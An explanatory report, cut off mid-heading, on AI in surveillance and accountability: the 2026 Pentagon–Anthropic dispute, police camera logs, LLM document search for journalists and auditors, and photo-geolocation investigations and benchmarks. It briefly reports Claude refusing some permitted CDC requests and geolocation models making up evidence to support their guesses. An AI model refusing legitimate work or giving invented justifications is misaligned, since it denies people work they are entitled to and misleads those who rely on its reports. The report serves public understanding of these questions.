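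Congress could settle whether federal agencies may buy sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but so far it has not. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban some of these purchases. It passed the House with bipartisan support in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. A broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending. Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance* reports that Senator Ron Wyden called the FBI's purchases "an outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment" and said AI made them especially dangerous.

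The intelligence agencies follow a 2024 framework that provides for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data. Each agency decides what counts as sensitive, and the framework does not require them to include data that reveals people's locations.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought publicly over the gap in the law. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

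In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The next month he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

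Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Much of this became public through court disclosure. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes months of emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with him. It also describes documents behind the designation that the Pentagon showed Anthropic only after the company sued.

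Anthropic argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", and that lawmakers had not written the existing rules with this in mind. Amodei's example was that the government can legally buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations, each harmless by itself, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

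The Pentagon's main objection was about who should decide. Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He feared that a hostile supplier might disable or alter the model during a war. He also said no special clause was needed because law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans.

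The point about unelected executives deserves to be taken seriously despite Hegseth's insults. A company that can stop the government from spying on citizens could also stop it from doing something voters want, and nobody can vote the company out. But a supplier that states its terms and offers to leave hasn't taken a decision away from anyone, because the Pentagon was able to hire a competitor and did so.

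Its assurance about existing law is weaker because officials do not count purchased data as mass domestic surveillance. An agency could therefore buy the locations of millions of Americans, use an LLM to search the data for likely protesters, and regard this as lawful until a court or Congress said otherwise.

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies to use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of them, including OpenAI, say their agreements ban mass domestic surveillance. Just Security argues that this depends on how "mass domestic surveillance" is defined. If the companies accept the Pentagon's definition, the ban does not cover data bought on the market.

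### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. It won in California on August 27. The judge found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a statute meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She thought the government's behavior did not fit its stated fear. Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after the formal designation, and agencies kept discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model.

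The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks they considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keeping it out of defense work.

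On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

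Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still use another company's AI on purchased data, because the California judge said it is free to choose its supplier. The courts are deciding how much a company can lose by saying no to the Pentagon, which will affect whether other companies try.

### Models that anyone can download

The dispute shows that a developer can refuse to supply its models to a government. It could refuse a newsroom or a protest group just as easily. Developers of *open-weight models* give up this power by publishing their models' parameters, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run them without asking permission.

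Anthropic's limit on surveillance depended on the Pentagon keeping a promise in its contract, because the company had little control over Claude once the military had it. According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, the company could not see what officials asked the model, change it or shut it down. An agency using an open-weight model would not have to make such a promise.

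Developers have one technical means of control, which is to train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. An agency using an open-weight model can train the refusals away itself. So can governments that no American company would knowingly supply, and they probably gain the most.

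A newsroom that runs a model on its own machines can keep leaked documents confidential, and officials can't cut off its access by pressuring a supplier. Both advantages matter to people investigating a powerful government. But a downloaded model doesn't come with records to search, so it is most useful to those who already have many records.

### The watchers leave logs

Surveillance systems also create records about the people who use them. Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and read their license plates, and police departments can share access to their cameras through a national network. When an officer searches the network, the system logs the officer's agency, the time and a stated reason. Each department whose cameras the search included can get a copy of the log entry. A public-records request to one small town can therefore reveal searches by police across the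 country.

*ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network* (2025), by the technology news site 404 Media, is based on a log that researchers requested from police in Danville, Illinois, and shared with the site's reporters. The log contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose, although ICE had no contract with Flock at the time.

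Another entry in the log showed that in May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman, giving as the reason that she had had an abortion. Without the log, outsiders would not have known to ask about the search. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records that came out later showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" over the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

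In *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters and Activists* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation analyzed more than 12 million license plate searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests. Some of these may have been legitimate, since people do commit crimes at protests.

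Hundreds of searches out of 12 million is less than one in 10,000, but this rate may understate abuse because the analysis can only find what officers admit to. Many enter only "investigation" as the reason, and an officer who has read these stories has a motive to do the same. Publishing the logs therefore makes later logs less informative, unless a city requires a case number that someone can check.

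The disclosures still had consequences. Austin, Texas, let its Flock contract lapse in the summer of 2025 after residents objected to the cameras. Evanston, Illinois, moved to end its contract that August, after a state audit found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. Because the cities were the customers, they could act without a court ruling or an act of Congress, and voters could pressure them directly.

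Records laws can also expose the people being watched. In Washington State, a man requested pictures taken by Flock cameras in Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley. Both cities turned their cameras off and went to court to avoid releasing the pictures. In November 2025 a judge ruled that the pictures were public records. The ruling comes close to creating Brin's city, where everyone can view every camera, and it would let a stalker look for a victim's car as easily as a reporter could look for a mayor's. A city could reasonably withhold the pictures and still release the search logs, which mostly describe what the police did. Officials who want to hide their searches will be tempted to cite privacy as a reason to withhold both.

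The logs are also easiest to get from the least powerful watchers. A town police department has to answer requests under its state's records law. The Defense Intelligence Agency decides internally who may search its database of American phones, and the public knows about those searches largely from a memo the agency wrote for Congress.

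## Searching leaks and public records

Someone who has obtained a leak still has to find the few pages that matter. The Panama Papers investigation of offshore companies, published in 2016, involved millions of documents and took journalists more than a year, even with a searchable index. That example comes from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation's (CNTI) June 2026 review of 44 studies. LLMs can now search such a collection by meaning and label every document in it, but this takes several steps, and each can fail unnoticed.

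### From a scanned page to a checked fact

Many documents arrive as scanned images, which optical character recognition (OCR) turns into text. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, uses a cheap OCR program for most files and a vision model for difficult ones. TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a presentation on an AI tool for auditors, reports a success rate of 70 to 75% for this step. If a page comes out garbled, later searches will probably miss it.

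A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a test of three AI tools on a reporting task with up to 300 documents. The full set came to about 923,000 tokens, nearly the limit for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a larger collection, software cuts the documents into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, which can separate a person's name from the sentence that incriminates them. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings.

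The software converts the reporter's question into a list of numbers too, and scores each chunk against it:

*similarity = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)*

*q* is the list for the question and *c* is the list for the chunk. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they have nothing in common. The software passes the best matches, say the top 20, to an LLM, which writes an answer with references. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The search can find "the patient expired" when the reporter asked about deaths. But if 200 chunks are relevant, the LLM receives only 20 of them, and its answer may still look complete.

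This kind of search suits a reporter who wants an example. A reporter who wants to count cases, or to say that there are none, needs a model to classify every document. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists did this in 2018 for the Implant Files, with an older kind of machine learning. It had more than 8 million reports of problems with medical devices, and many of the reports described deaths indirectly. The consortium trained a model to recognize such language and found over 2,100 deaths that had been reported as malfunctions or injuries. Journalists then checked the results, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *Leveraging AI and Technology to Investigate Power*.

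LLMs can invent things even when they are given source documents. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested small models that newsrooms can run on their own computers, and scored the models' reports on an index of how severe the inventions were. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored 1.50 on legal and business documents about Donald Trump's interests in Scotland, but 22.50 on a collection about AI and the environment, where it often referred to documents and facts that its search had not found. The paper's tentative explanation is that the model had already learned a lot about that subject in training. If so, reporters should be most suspicious of a model's answers about well-known subjects.

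The models in that test were good at copying the labels that identify each source passage, so a citation that leads to a real page is weak evidence that the claim is right. Someone has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim.

Checking the documents a model flags catches its false alarms but not the documents it missed. To estimate the misses, reporters can read a random sample of what it rejected. Suppose a model flags 1,000 documents out of 100,000, and a reporter reads a random 300 of the other 99,000 and finds nothing relevant. By a standard rule of thumb, the reporter can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 300, or 1%, of the rejected documents are relevant. But 1% of 99,000 is 990, so the model may still have missed almost as many documents as it flagged. The sample is good enough for a story that rests on the flagged documents, but it can't support a claim that a company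 never discussed a danger.

Sometimes a simpler tool works better than generative AI. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, tried to digitize disclosure forms with generative AI but could not get reliable data, so it went back to a free program written by a journalist, according to GIJN's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing*.

Results can also be hard to reproduce, because two reporters who give a model the same prompt may get different answers. Northwestern University's *Global AI challenge to transform investigative journalism* (2026) announced a contest that required full logs for this reason. Teams had to use Claude to find news in lobbying disclosures and congressional press releases, and hand in a workflow that others could repeat on new data.

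### Languages and outside servers

AI makes it much easier to start investigating leaks in foreign languages. The Record reports that a researcher named Goldstein received a link to a pile of PDFs in Mandarin. He first took them for spam, then realized they were a leak and pasted chunks into an LLM to find out what they contained. They appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a little-known company in Beijing.

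AI works less well in languages with little training data. The studies CNTI reviewed report that AI tools often fail at transcription and analysis in languages other than English, and perform poorly even in French. Some of this research is probably out of date, since models have improved quickly. Still, a reporter who doesn't know the language can't tell when a fluent translation is wrong.

GIJN warns that uploading a leak to a commercial service can expose journalists and their sources to legal and security risks. A government that wants to find a leaker could demand the files from the company that runs the service, and the newsroom might not find out. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists offers a free program, Datashare, that indexes and searches documents on a newsroom's own machines. The small models in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* would keep a source safest,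 but they were also the ones that invented facts. They date from 2025 and newer ones are probably better, but a newsroom may still have to choose between using the best model and protecting its source.

### The Associated Press and the Landasoft leak

The Associated Press (AP) used an LLM in its series on surveillance technology, which won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting. Freelancer Yael Grauer obtained a trove of emails and documents in 2021, pitched the story to another outlet, and then took the files to AP, according to Study Hall's *From Layoff To Pulitzer* (2026). She and four AP journalists based seven articles on the files. The Pulitzer Prizes (2026) praised the team for following surveillance tools from Silicon Valley to China and back to "secret new uses by the U.S. Border Patrol."

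The trove contained a large database and over 20,000 internal emails from Landasoft, a Chinese company whose software helped police choose whom to detain in the Xinjiang region. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) lists the team's other sources. An intermediary gave AP thousands of pages of classified documents that a whistleblower had carried out of China. ChinaFile, a digital magazine, supplied over 4,000 procurement bids. Reporters also gathered hundreds of brochures and presentations, some at police trade fairs.

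The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI* reports that AP used the LLM to search tens of thousands of the leaked documents. Kang's account of how AP did the investigation doesn't mention a language model, and it describes work that a search tool could not have done.

To check that the leak was real, reporters looked up phone numbers from the files and compared the contents with public information. Chinese corporate records showed that Landasoft had been a reseller of i2, IBM's software for police analysis. In the emails, Landasoft staff said they had copied their software from i2 and adapted it for China. Three outside experts judged the classified documents authentic. The team also spoke to more than 100 sources, including dozens of current and former executives, officials and engineers from China, most of whom would talk only anonymously. The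 Chinese authorities tracked down some AP reporters and took them in for questioning.

AP concluded in its main story, republished by Fortune (2025), that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. IBM and the other companies that replied said they had obeyed all laws, sanctions and export controls.

The reporting took three years. Even if the model cut months of reading to a few days, it could not shorten the search for sources, and reporters still had to persuade frightened engineers to talk. The team also needed the files, which Grauer obtained a year before ChatGPT existed. The prize is good evidence that an LLM can be useful in a major investigation, but not that it can replace much of the work.

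### What the Pulitzer entrants used AI for

AP was one of a record eight Pulitzer honorees, five winners and three finalists, that disclosed using AI in 2026. The prizes began asking about AI in 2024, when two winners said they had used it, according to Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI*. The number may have risen partly because people are less embarrassed to admit using AI. Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, said the industry now accepts that "AI is here to stay", though perhaps not for writing or editing entries.

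The entrants relied on their models to very different degrees. After the 2025 floods in Kerr County, Texas, The Wall Street Journal wrote a program to collect all the public minutes, agendas and transcripts on the county's website. An internal tool called WSJPT summarized every page, and language models picked out references to earlier floods. For a story on how the Securities and Exchange Commission had policed cryptocurrency since 2017, New York Times reporters spent months reading and classifying more than 10,000 documents, including over 700 federal lawsuits, before having GPT-5 check their classifications. These details are in 凤凰网's *报告称2026普利策奖5个获奖和3个入围项目披露使用AI创新高* (2026), a Chinese summary of Nieman Lab's reporting.

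The Journal's approach saves far more labor, but if its model missed a flood, reporters might never have seen the page. Reporters at the Times still did all the reading and used the model as a second check. The Minnesota Star Tribune had ChatGPT translate a shooter's diary written in imitation Cyrillic letters, then had language experts check the translation.

The Times relies on AI more heavily elsewhere. Cheatsheet, its spreadsheet-like program, has supported dozens of investigations, according to its Online Journalism Awards entry. For an article on Donald Trump's age and mental fitness, reporters used it to score more than 6 million words of his speeches for rambling, fixation and profanity. They then narrowed the results to a small set of examples and checked those closely. A scoring error does little harm in this case because readers can judge the quotations themselves.

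Errors matter more when the model's output is the finding. The Times collected 525,000 images while investigating the sexualized deepfakes that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was posting in large numbers on the social network X. It used one vision model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and reported that at least 41% of posts likely contained sexualized images of women. Half a million images are too many to check by hand, so the reliability of such a figure depends on the models' error rates, which have to be estimated from a sample that people check.

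The Times built an AI agent that answers reporters' questions about the Epstein files, which included 1.1 million emails and 200,000 images and videos. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026), a paper on the tool, calls this "agentic search". Such an agent can run a search, read the results and decide what to look for next, which makes it less likely to stop at the first 20 matches. The Times's agent also recognizes duplicates, compares what it finds with what the newsroom already knew, and produces leads with citations within minutes.

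All these examples are successes, because newsrooms don't enter failures for prizes. A team in Norway described one failure at a conference. It spent more than two years comparing reported fish catches with quotas to try to expose cheating, but found no clear discrepancies, GIJN reports. The team turned the data into a tool for looking up who owns which boats.

### Brazil's robot auditor

Public auditors have an advantage over journalists because they can usually get the records and can often stop a payment. Their use of AI therefore shows what cheap analysis can do for people who watch officials when getting records and acting on findings are less of an obstacle.

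Brazil's Comptroller General's Office (CGU), which audits the federal executive, began building a program called Alice in 2014. It started from a list of 21 common ways that calls for bids shut out competitors. Auditors had been reading calls in advance only when they received a complaint or chose to look. The office also lost 28% of its staff between 2012 and 2020, while federal purchases grew (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, *Alice*, 2022).

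Alice collects new purchases every day, searches their documents for suspicious wording, and compares them with 23 databases. It runs about 40 tests and emails alerts to auditors and the agency making the purchase. For the largest and riskiest purchases, it opens an audit automatically. Auditors have eight days from publication to confirm or dismiss the alert, which is often early enough to correct the call for bids before bidding starts. Alice mostly matches text and data against fixed rules, which was possible well before LLMs.

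The office's figures for 2021 show how few purchases reach a person:

| Stage | Purchases or alerts | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases Alice screened | 139,566 | |
| Within the CGU's authority | 35,461 | 25% |
| Alerts | 4,528 | 13% |
| Alerts with a recorded analysis | 646 | 14% |

Auditors' analyses cover only one alert in seven, though auditors may have settled others with a phone call and left no record. An auditor who analyzes an alert may still dismiss it. In 2023, Alice screened 190,923 purchases and its alerts led to 203 audits, about one for every 940 purchases, according to the OECD's *Robot Alice*. Those audits covered purchases worth R$27 billion, so auditors were choosing the large ones.

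How much money Alice has saved depends heavily on how one counts. Officials suspended or canceled R$9.7 billion in calls for bids after its alerts between 2019 and June 2022, but the CGU attributes only a little over R$1.3 billion in financial benefits to it from 2019 to 2022. The first total includes the full value of each suspended call. If an agency suspends a R$100 million purchase, fixes an unfair clause, and later buys the same goods for R$95 million, that total rises by R$100 million although taxpayers have saved R$5 million.

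The audit court, the TCU, has used its own version of Alice since 2016, and the same problem appears there. Rocha and colleagues cite the court's count of R$3.8 billion in benefits for 2019 alone. Menezes (2022), a master's thesis based on the court's decisions and reports, found that Alice had helped prevent about R$291 million in improper spending from 2017 to 2020. The court's figure for one year is 13 times the thesis's figure for four. The thesis probably comes closer to what most people mean by money saved, though it could miss savings that officials made without a formal ruling. Both figures are mostly spending prevented rather than money recovered. Recovering money after a contract has ended takes slow and expensive proceedings, which is why the auditors wanted to act earlier.

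The TCU has since rebuilt a related tool, Alice 360, around LLMs. One AI agent sorts each purchased item into a category and picks out the features that affect its price. Another compares similar items and flags price differences. A third reviews the categories every week, and a person must approve its changes. In a pilot with eight organizations, one of the TCU's audit departments completed four investigations in three hours, compared with one before. Inspectors in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul confirmed overpricing in the field.

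These numbers come from slides promoting the tool, so they warrant some caution. TCU advertises a "success rate" of 70 to 75% and calls it an ideal balance between cost and accuracy. But a later slide gives the same figure as the share of documents that the OCR reads successfully, and auditors could learn little from that about how many accusations of overpricing are right. The fourfold gain is listed under user feedback, with no sign of a controlled comparison.

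The pilot also shows that budget and staff still limit an audit office when analysis is cheap. Each organization sets a minimum value for the purchases it wants analyzed, with examples ranging from about $2,000 to $190,000. A low minimum catches more problems but costs more in AI fees and creates more alerts for people to investigate, so the TCU recommends a higher minimum to small audit offices.

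Citizens have also tried this without official powers. Operação Serenata de Amor, a volunteer project that began in 2016, built a program called Rosie to check the expense claims of members of Brazil's lower house. Rosie looked for suspicious claims, such as unusually expensive meals, and posted them on Twitter. Like Alice, it used public records. But the volunteers could only ask a politician to explain or repay a claim, while Alice's users can get a purchase suspended.

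### Do small newsrooms gain the most?

In theory, cheap AI document review should help small newsrooms most, because a paper with two reporters could never have read a million pages, while the Times could at least have made a start. Two small Chicago nonprofits, City Bureau and the Invisible Institute, used machine learning on police misconduct files to investigate how police had neglected missing-person cases. Their series was one of the two Pulitzer winners that disclosed AI use in 2024. Cuestión Pública, a small Colombian outlet, built a system called Odin that searches its past investigations and drafts background for breaking news, cutting hours of work to minutes.

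The studies that CNTI reviewed mostly suggest the opposite. Small and local newsrooms are less able to pay to build or adapt AI tools, and some lack reliable internet. A two-person paper also has no technical staff. Tools made for one investigation are often useless for the next because each investigation is different. Journalists interviewed at 25 Dutch news organizations had struggled to explain what they needed to technical staff, who often worked outside the newsroom and planned their projects months ahead.

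Some of these barriers are falling. Many of the studies are based on interviews and on tools that required programming, but a reporter can now ask an LLM for a search in ordinary words. Processing fees are also a minor problem. Processing the Epstein files would cost about $500, which most newsrooms can afford.

Labor costs are harder to reduce. CNTI describes a "cost disease", in which AI speeds up parts of an investigation without reducing the total labor much, while it makes advertising and public relations far more productive. Those industries can then offer good researchers and writers higher pay, which draws staff away from newsrooms. If that continues, cheap analysis could leave local papers with fewer reporters to check what their better software finds.

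Language adds to the inequality. A study of 34 investigative journalists in five East African countries found that some newsrooms judge competence by a person's English rather than investigative skill. AI tools that work best in English further favor those who already speak it. Journalists in the region have still used software that matches variant spellings of names to connect government records with leaked documents, and exposed collusion over municipal contracts. They had to do much of the checking by hand.

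Newsrooms may gain more from sharing tools than from each building its own. CalMatters runs a system called Digital Democracy that records every word, vote and campaign donation involving California's state legislators, whose capitol many local papers no longer send anyone to cover. A password-protected section lists possible stories for journalists. GIJN reports that these were boring at first and improved after editors gave feedback on what counts as news. The system then flagged that some legislators were killing controversial bills by not voting, which let them avoid going on record as opposed. Reporters still needed months to turn that lead into a story.

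Audit offices share their tools too. The TCU has shared the code of its chatbot for auditors more than 136 times, with other Brazilian public bodies and oversight agencies abroad. Journalists can't share leaked files as freely, because doing so could endanger the source or lose them the scoop. Grauer had the Landasoft files to herself, but she still needed a large news agency with a reporter in Beijing to turn them into a story.

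## Investigating from public photos, video and satellite images

Investigators without a leak can often start from what bystanders post online. An *open-source investigation* uses material that anyone can obtain without a secret source or a lawsuit, such as social media videos, satellite images and public registers. But nobody vouches for this material. A clip labeled as today's bombing may be years old and from another country, so investigators spend most of their time proving where and when it was filmed.

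### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. About 175 people died, most of them children, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and some people claimed that the IRGC had bombed it.

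Investigators first had to collect footage before it disappeared. For New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), a reporter scanned Telegram channels where Iranians share eyewitness videos, and knew about the school within an hour. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath and the rescue, and four from funerals. People delete posts, and social networks compress videos and strip out *metadata*, the hidden details of when and where a device made a file. GIJN therefore advises journalists to download the original file rather than record the screen. Careful investigators also compute a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, so they can show a court that they haven't tampered with it.

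To find where a video was filmed, investigators match fixed features, such as a water tower or a bend in the road, to maps and older satellite images. One match is weak evidence, because many towns have a water tower, so they look for several features in the same arrangement. If two landmarks line up in the picture, the camera was somewhere on the straight line through both. A second pair gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

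Shadows help to fix the time:

*tan(angle of the sun above the horizon) = height of an object / length of its shadow*

Investigators can use shadows to estimate when a photo or video was taken. If a 3-meter pole casts a 4-meter shadow, the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. The sun usually reaches that height twice a day, and the direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon. Bellingcat, an investigative collective, used this method in *Two Waves of Bombing* and found that missiles came in two waves, the first of which probably hit a school. Investigators can also synchronize clips from different phones by matching a sound recorded in each, such as an explosion.

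Satellite images then provided evidence that did not depend on anyone in Minab. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (2026) used images from the company Planet Labs to show that missiles had also struck a health clinic and other buildings, and three outside experts agreed. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters. This looks like a planned strike on the compound, and NPR suggests that the planners may have used outdated information, although an online search could have shown them that the building was a school.

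Bellingcat was the first to analyze a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the area next to the school, according to PolitiFact. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The video doesn't show a missile hitting the school itself, so investigators had to infer that the same attack destroyed it. The timing and the line of explosions make this a good inference.

President Trump suggested on March 9 that Iran might have Tomahawks too. Defense Secretary Hegseth said the next day that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." News organizations later reported that the US military's investigation had also found the United States responsible. AP (2026) reported that in July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration still had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings.

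### Ten thousand files from Bangladesh

Investigators used AI for part of "Battleground Uttara", an investigation of how police and security forces attacked protesters in a district of Dhaka during Bangladesh's uprising of July 2024. It draws on the Bangladesh Protest Archive, which holds more than 10,000 images and videos. In *Symposium on Visual Investigations*, Eron, Edwards and Issacharoff (2026) describe the investigation, which was still unpublished in September 2026.

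People built the archive. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that helped create it, says the collectors took only footage of violence in which someone came to harm. They searched for words that protesters used in the street, because generic terms such as "protest" worked less well. (AI can help with this step too. BBC Eye, a documentary team, built a group of AI agents called Haystack to collect and analyze posts about Russian nationalist vigilantes, according to the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*.)

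The researchers then ran the files through VSIN, a platform for analyzing video. It first found duplicates, including shortened or lower-quality copies, and suggested which copy was the original. Next, AI models answered questions about each file. A yes to "Do uniformed individuals appear?" could trigger follow-up questions about what they were doing and whether they used weapons. Google's Gemini described the footage in 30-second pieces, so a researcher could search for "pink shirt" and get a list of moments in different videos. Another model drew boxes around anything that looked like a weapon.

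VSIN also asked Gemini for likely coordinates and addresses. Gemini correctly located a bus stand from a partly hidden petrol station sign. But it placed one video at a college because of a sign that only marked the start of the road to the college. It also mistook Chankharpul for nearby Fulbaria because a police box in the picture bore the name of the Fulbaria Traffic Zone, which includes Chankharpul. A local would probably catch both mistakes, but a foreign researcher might trust the signs.

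People had to check every finding. Eron and his co-authors say VSIN helped the team find relevant footage faster. But they report no figures for time saved or error rates, and Issacharoff created the platform, so their account is better evidence of how the work is done than of how well the software performs.

The researchers also acknowledge that a model's description depends on its instructions. It may call someone in a video a "protester" if the prompt mentions human rights research, and a "rioter" or "criminal" if it mentions threats to public order. The researchers tried to avoid this by asking only about visible details such as smoke, guns and handcuffs. A security service could use the public-order prompt on the same files. VSIN can also match faces and voices across videos, so an archive of violence against protesters could help a later government track the protesters.

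Bangladesh's courts now accept digital records as evidence, but whoever submits them still has to prove that they are authentic and that nobody mishandled them. Eron and his co-authors don't know whether an investigator can document a commercial model's decisions well enough for a court. It is probably safest to use the model only to find footage, and to prove the case from what a person can see in that footage.

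### How well AI can place a photo

Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, wrote in April 2025 that LLMs had become dramatically better at geolocation since 2023. Willison (2025) quotes him comparing them to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster, though the cook still has to check the result.

Bellingcat's tests from that year show how unevenly the models improved. In June it ran 500 tests with 25 of its own holiday photos, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first. Two months later it compared 24 models on 20 of the photos, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* ranked Google's AI Mode first and found GPT-5 considerably worse than o4-mini-high. One photo showed a beach hotel in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models identified the country but not the town, two versions of GPT-5 placed it in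 France, and only AI Mode got the town right. By then OpenAI had removed o4-mini-high from ChatGPT, so investigators who had relied on it there could not rerun their searches.

A larger study from August 2025, *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), tested 25 models on four sets of pictures. The best model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of images like those people post on social media within 1 kilometer of their true location. About 85% of the pictures in that set contained text. GPT-4.1 placed 19% of 3,000 more varied Flickr photos within 1 kilometer, and only 12% of street views from around the world within 100 kilometers.

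In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech compared AI models with three top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a Street View scene is. The players, who included the 2025 world champion, Radu Casapu, named the right country for 90% to 97% of the scenes, and the best model did so for 91%.

The models were much worse at explaining their answers. The players had written down the clues they used, such as the shape of a signpost, and the researchers scored other explanations of the same scene by how well they matched those clues. A second expert's explanation scored 57 out of 100 on average, and the best model's scored 44. An LLM that knew the location but never saw the picture scored 18, and the small open-weight models scored between 22 and 29. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he thinks the models recognize a place and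 then go "hunting for evidence to support that", some of which they make up. This is a problem for investigators, who need clues that other people can check.

Newer models have caught up with most human experts at working out where a photo was taken. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on 6,000 Flickr photos without metadata, web search or other tools. Half of a model's guesses were closer to the true location than the median error in this table.

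| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

The top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 kilometers, but that is on Street View scenes rather than these photos. The models might also have seen the photos in training, although Anthropic got similar results with newer photos.

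Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, found in November that the best human players were still ahead. They tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. The game gives fewer points the farther away a guess is:

*points = 5,000 × e^(−10d/D)*

Here *d* is the error and *D* is 14,917 kilometers, a measure of the size of the map. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 kilometers. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 kilometers. Opus 4.8 could move along the street for a limited number of steps. Its score rose to 4,646, or about 110 kilometers, when the researchers stopped it from moving. They did not test the Mythos models, so the two studies don't really conflict.

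None of these models can locate a photo precisely enough to prove where a missile landed. Even Mythos Preview missed by more than a kilometer on three photos out of four. In Mao and colleagues' test, the five models best at naming places identified the country more than 80% of the time, but the street in only three to five of 11 cases. AI is therefore most useful when an investigator has no idea where to start, whereas the researchers in Uttara already knew the city and had to find the right corner.

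### Finding the person who filmed

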